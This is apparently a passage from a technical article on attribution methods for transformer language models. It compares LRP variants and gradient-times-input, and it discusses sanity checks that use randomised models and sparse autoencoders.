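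Position can leave a much stronger pattern. In a model that predicts the next word, each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over three tokens, and half of each token's relevance skips the attention layer through the residual connection. If all the relevance starts on the last token, the first, second and third tokens have 32, 24 and 44 per cent of it after two layers. After ten layers, the first token has about 90 per cent, because relevance that reaches it cannot leave. Methods with negative scores won't follow these shares exactly, but a bright first token is weak evidence of learning.

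Similarly, in trained models, some attribution methods give a high score to the special marker that many models place at the start of the text, although it contains no information about the sentence. The high score may be faithful if the model uses the marker, so a tester should compare maps with and without it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes positional attribution as the missing ingredient in explaining transformers.

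### Passing relevance through attention

An attention layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each row of $A$ shows how much one token takes from each of the others, so researchers once hoped to use these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace argued against this in 2019. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, and You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, credit them with clarifying when attention weights can be informative. The weights have an obvious limitation as heatmaps, though, because they stay the same whichever output the user wants to explain.

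CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values, so it can't show why a token attended to one word and not another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends relevance through both the weights and the values.

Their rule for a product $y=ab$ gives half of $y$'s relevance to each factor. This is a natural choice because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product. Applied to $O=AV$, the rule gives the attention weight $A_{ji}$

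$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the values receive the other half in the same way. The product rule also suits gated layers, which multiply one set of activations by another.

Relevance that reaches the attention weights must then pass back through the softmax. If $z_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the matching output and $R_i$ the relevance of that output, the input receives

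$$z_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

This rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ in every position, so part of its output behaves like a bias. When they tried two earlier rules that force conservation, the scores for one passage grew to about $10^{15}$ and the map looked like random noise.

Normalisation layers divide a token's features by a common measure of their size, and both CP-LRP and AttnLRP hold this divisor constant. Suppose a token has two features, 3 and 4, and the layer divides them by their root mean square, about 3.54. If the logit is the first output, 0.85, LRP gives the map $(0.85,0)$. Gradient-times-input gives $(0.54,-0.54)$. Its two scores sum to zero because scaling all the inputs by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The second score is negative because raising the second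 feature raises the divisor, which lowers the logit.

### Gradient-times-input with frozen parts

The table shows how the three methods treat each operation. For activation functions, it gives the factor that multiplies the backward signal.

| Operation | Gradient-times-input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Signed contributions | Same | Same |
| Activation function $g$ | $g'(z)$ | $g(z)/z$ | $g(z)/z$ |
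| Normalisation | Differentiates the divisor | Holds the divisor constant | Holds the divisor constant |
| Attention weights times values | Full relevance to both | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | Ordinary derivative | Receives nothing | Ordinary derivative |

The two factors in the second row are equal for ReLUs but differ for smoother functions such as GELU, which many transformers use. At $z=1$, GELU's derivative is 1.08 and its ratio $g(z)/z$ is 0.84.

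Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that a program can still compute both kinds of LRP as gradient-times-input if it freezes parts of the network. Freezing means that the program uses a quantity as normal in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. For the product rule, the program replaces $y=ab$ with

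$$\hat y=\tfrac12ab+\big[\tfrac12ab\big]_{\text{frozen}}$$

The output is unchanged, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b/2$ instead of $b$. Multiplying by $a$ gives half the product, as AttnLRP requires. Freezing $g(z)/z$ and the normalisation divisor handles the other modified operations. For CP-LRP, the program freezes the attention weights.

This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the AttnLRP software library, in tests on BERT and Llama. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach to compute LRP for forecasting models. A tester can find coding errors by running an explicit LRP program and a frozen-gradient program on the same sentence and comparing the results, but matching results are not evidence that the explanation is right. For CP-LRP, Arras and colleagues also suggest setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add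 up to the logit.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues also compared the methods on a task where the deciding word is known. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences of this kind and applied the methods to the difference between the logits of the plural and singular verb. The comparison used only the 92 to 97 per cent of cases in which the models chose the right form.

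The first three columns of the table give the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The last column gives the share of all positive relevance that fell on the subject. ALTI-Logit follows the logit's components back through the residual connections and attention layers. It was not available for BERT.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Positive relevance on subject, Llama-3.2-1B |
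|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 | 0.288 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 | 0.221 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 | 0.387 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.151 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 | 0.183 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.127 |

Gradient-times-input did slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 small, while both kinds of LRP found the subject in over 70 per cent of sentences. The calculations differ only in the frozen parts, which therefore make a large practical difference. No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit also led on the larger GPT-2 and AttnLRP on the larger Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why.

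The signs of the scores were much less reliable. The test expected a positive score for the subject and a score of zero or less for every other token. By that standard, AttnLRP gave only 38 per cent of tokens the right sign on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the standard is poor, because other words can legitimately support a plural verb, as "these" does in "these keys".

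Testing attributions against a known answer works only if that answer is correct. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a later one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. The score is the average of 1/rank for the subject's highest-ranked token.

The comparison still does not control for position. Arras and colleagues show maps for the five sentences with the largest logit differences on Llama-3.2-1B. In all five, the subject comes immediately before the verb, so a method that always highlighted the last token would have looked right. Scoring that rule on the whole dataset, along with maps from an untrained Llama, would show how much of each method's success depends on a trained model.

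### Should attention weights get credit?

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on Llama and BERT, but not on GPT-2. Results also vary across other tests. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews in order of their attribution scores, highest first and then lowest first, and measured the area between the two curves. On LLaMA 2-7b, the area was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and 0.12 for gradient-times-input. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the areas were 10.93, 7.85 and 0.18.

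The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was largest on Mixtral 8x7b, which has gated layers and sends each token to only some of its sub-networks. When the model answered questions about a text, AttnLRP's top token lay inside the annotated answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent.

You et al. instead compared the maps with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT's input. For short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's correlation with this effect was 0.52 and AttnLRP's was 0.22. For full reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from treating attention weights as constants in the middle and later layers.

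These results can all be correct, because removing one word and removing many in sequence measure different effects. In the BERT comparison, however, You et al. divided each map by the sum of its scores before computing correlations. If that sum is negative, the division reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation. Recomputing the correlations without the division would show whether this affected the ranking.

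They also found that AttnLRP's product rule can give different maps for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. A program that multiplies the first two inputs first gives the map $(6,6,12)$, while one that multiplies the last two first gives $(12,6,6)$. Setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both programs. In two simplified attention networks with identical weights and outputs, this difference in order reduced the correlation between AttnLRP maps to 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between its two products, so programs can't regroup them this way, but experimenters should be careful when comparing networks that arrange their multiplications differently.

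### How to randomise a transformer

As with images, the tester should explain the same output throughout, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is". The main decision is which parameters to randomise. GPT-2 and BERT use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. If the tester starts at the output layer and works down, randomising that layer also changes the input embeddings, unless the tester first makes a separate copy of the matrix.

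Embeddings complicate the test in another way. Randomizing an image model's weights leaves the pixel values unchanged, but randomizing a language model's embeddings changes both the gradient and the input in gradient-times-input. A map that only reflected the lengths of the embeddings would therefore also change, and might seem sensitive to the whole network. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates the effect of the layers above them but leaves much of the training in place. The residual connections carry the last token's embedding directly to the output layer, so if that layer is also still trained, the model may still partly predict which words tend to follow that token, even when the attention layers in between are random.

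Normalisation layers have learned multipliers that can make some features count far more than others. Position encodings may also be learned, or they may come from a fixed formula, which leaves nothing to randomise. It is therefore more informative to do two runs, one that randomises every learned parameter and one that keeps the embeddings and output matrix but randomises the rest. If a map changes in the first run but not in the second, the attention and feed-forward layers probably have little influence on it.

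The comparisons by Arras and colleagues and by You and colleagues don't include an untrained language model, and the main comparison in *AttnLRP* uses random scores instead. They provide evidence about which methods find influential tokens, but don't show how much the maps depend on training. This matters beyond heatmaps because researchers now use attribution to steer text generation and to locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, as *Playing the Network Backward* points out.

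### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An untrained baseline can also test tools that explain a model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction $d_j$, called a feature, corresponds to a concept that the language model uses, such as legal terminology.

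Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- A model with all its parameters redrawn from normal distributions that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix.
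- The same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix kept.
- The model's actual starting weights, which Pythia's developers published.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

Heap and colleagues tested whether a feature was interpretable by having a larger language model write a description of it from examples of text that activated it. The same model then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The researchers repeated this for 100 features from each autoencoder and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

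On the largest model in the study, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version that received noise scored near chance. It had all its trained layers but no stable link between a word and its embedding. The random versions had that link but no trained layers, so a high score evidently depends much more on the link than on what the layers have learned.

The features still differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed lower in the random models, where many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, and residual connections help a random network preserve the word's identity, so a feature can get a high interpretability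 score without any learned computation.

Other results show that the score can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that it did so for one-layer transformers, and in Heap and colleagues' experiments, random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Sparse autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because concepts in text often coincide with rare words, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

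In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another did the same to the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each feature direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives their main results on real language-model activations.

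| Measure | Random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are small, but "random" is too strong a word for the soft-frozen version. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, because its activations have 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen version can therefore learn a lot. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter control, although they still train the rest of the autoencoder.

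A test on artificial data gives clearer evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the directions that make them up. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. TopK, a type that allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, TopK recovered only 43 per cent, and the other three types recovered between 7 and 9 per cent.

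Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so the choice of a weaker type can't explain their result. Even an autoencoder that recovered every direction perfectly could give high interpretability scores on an untrained transformer, because those directions might simply represent individual words.
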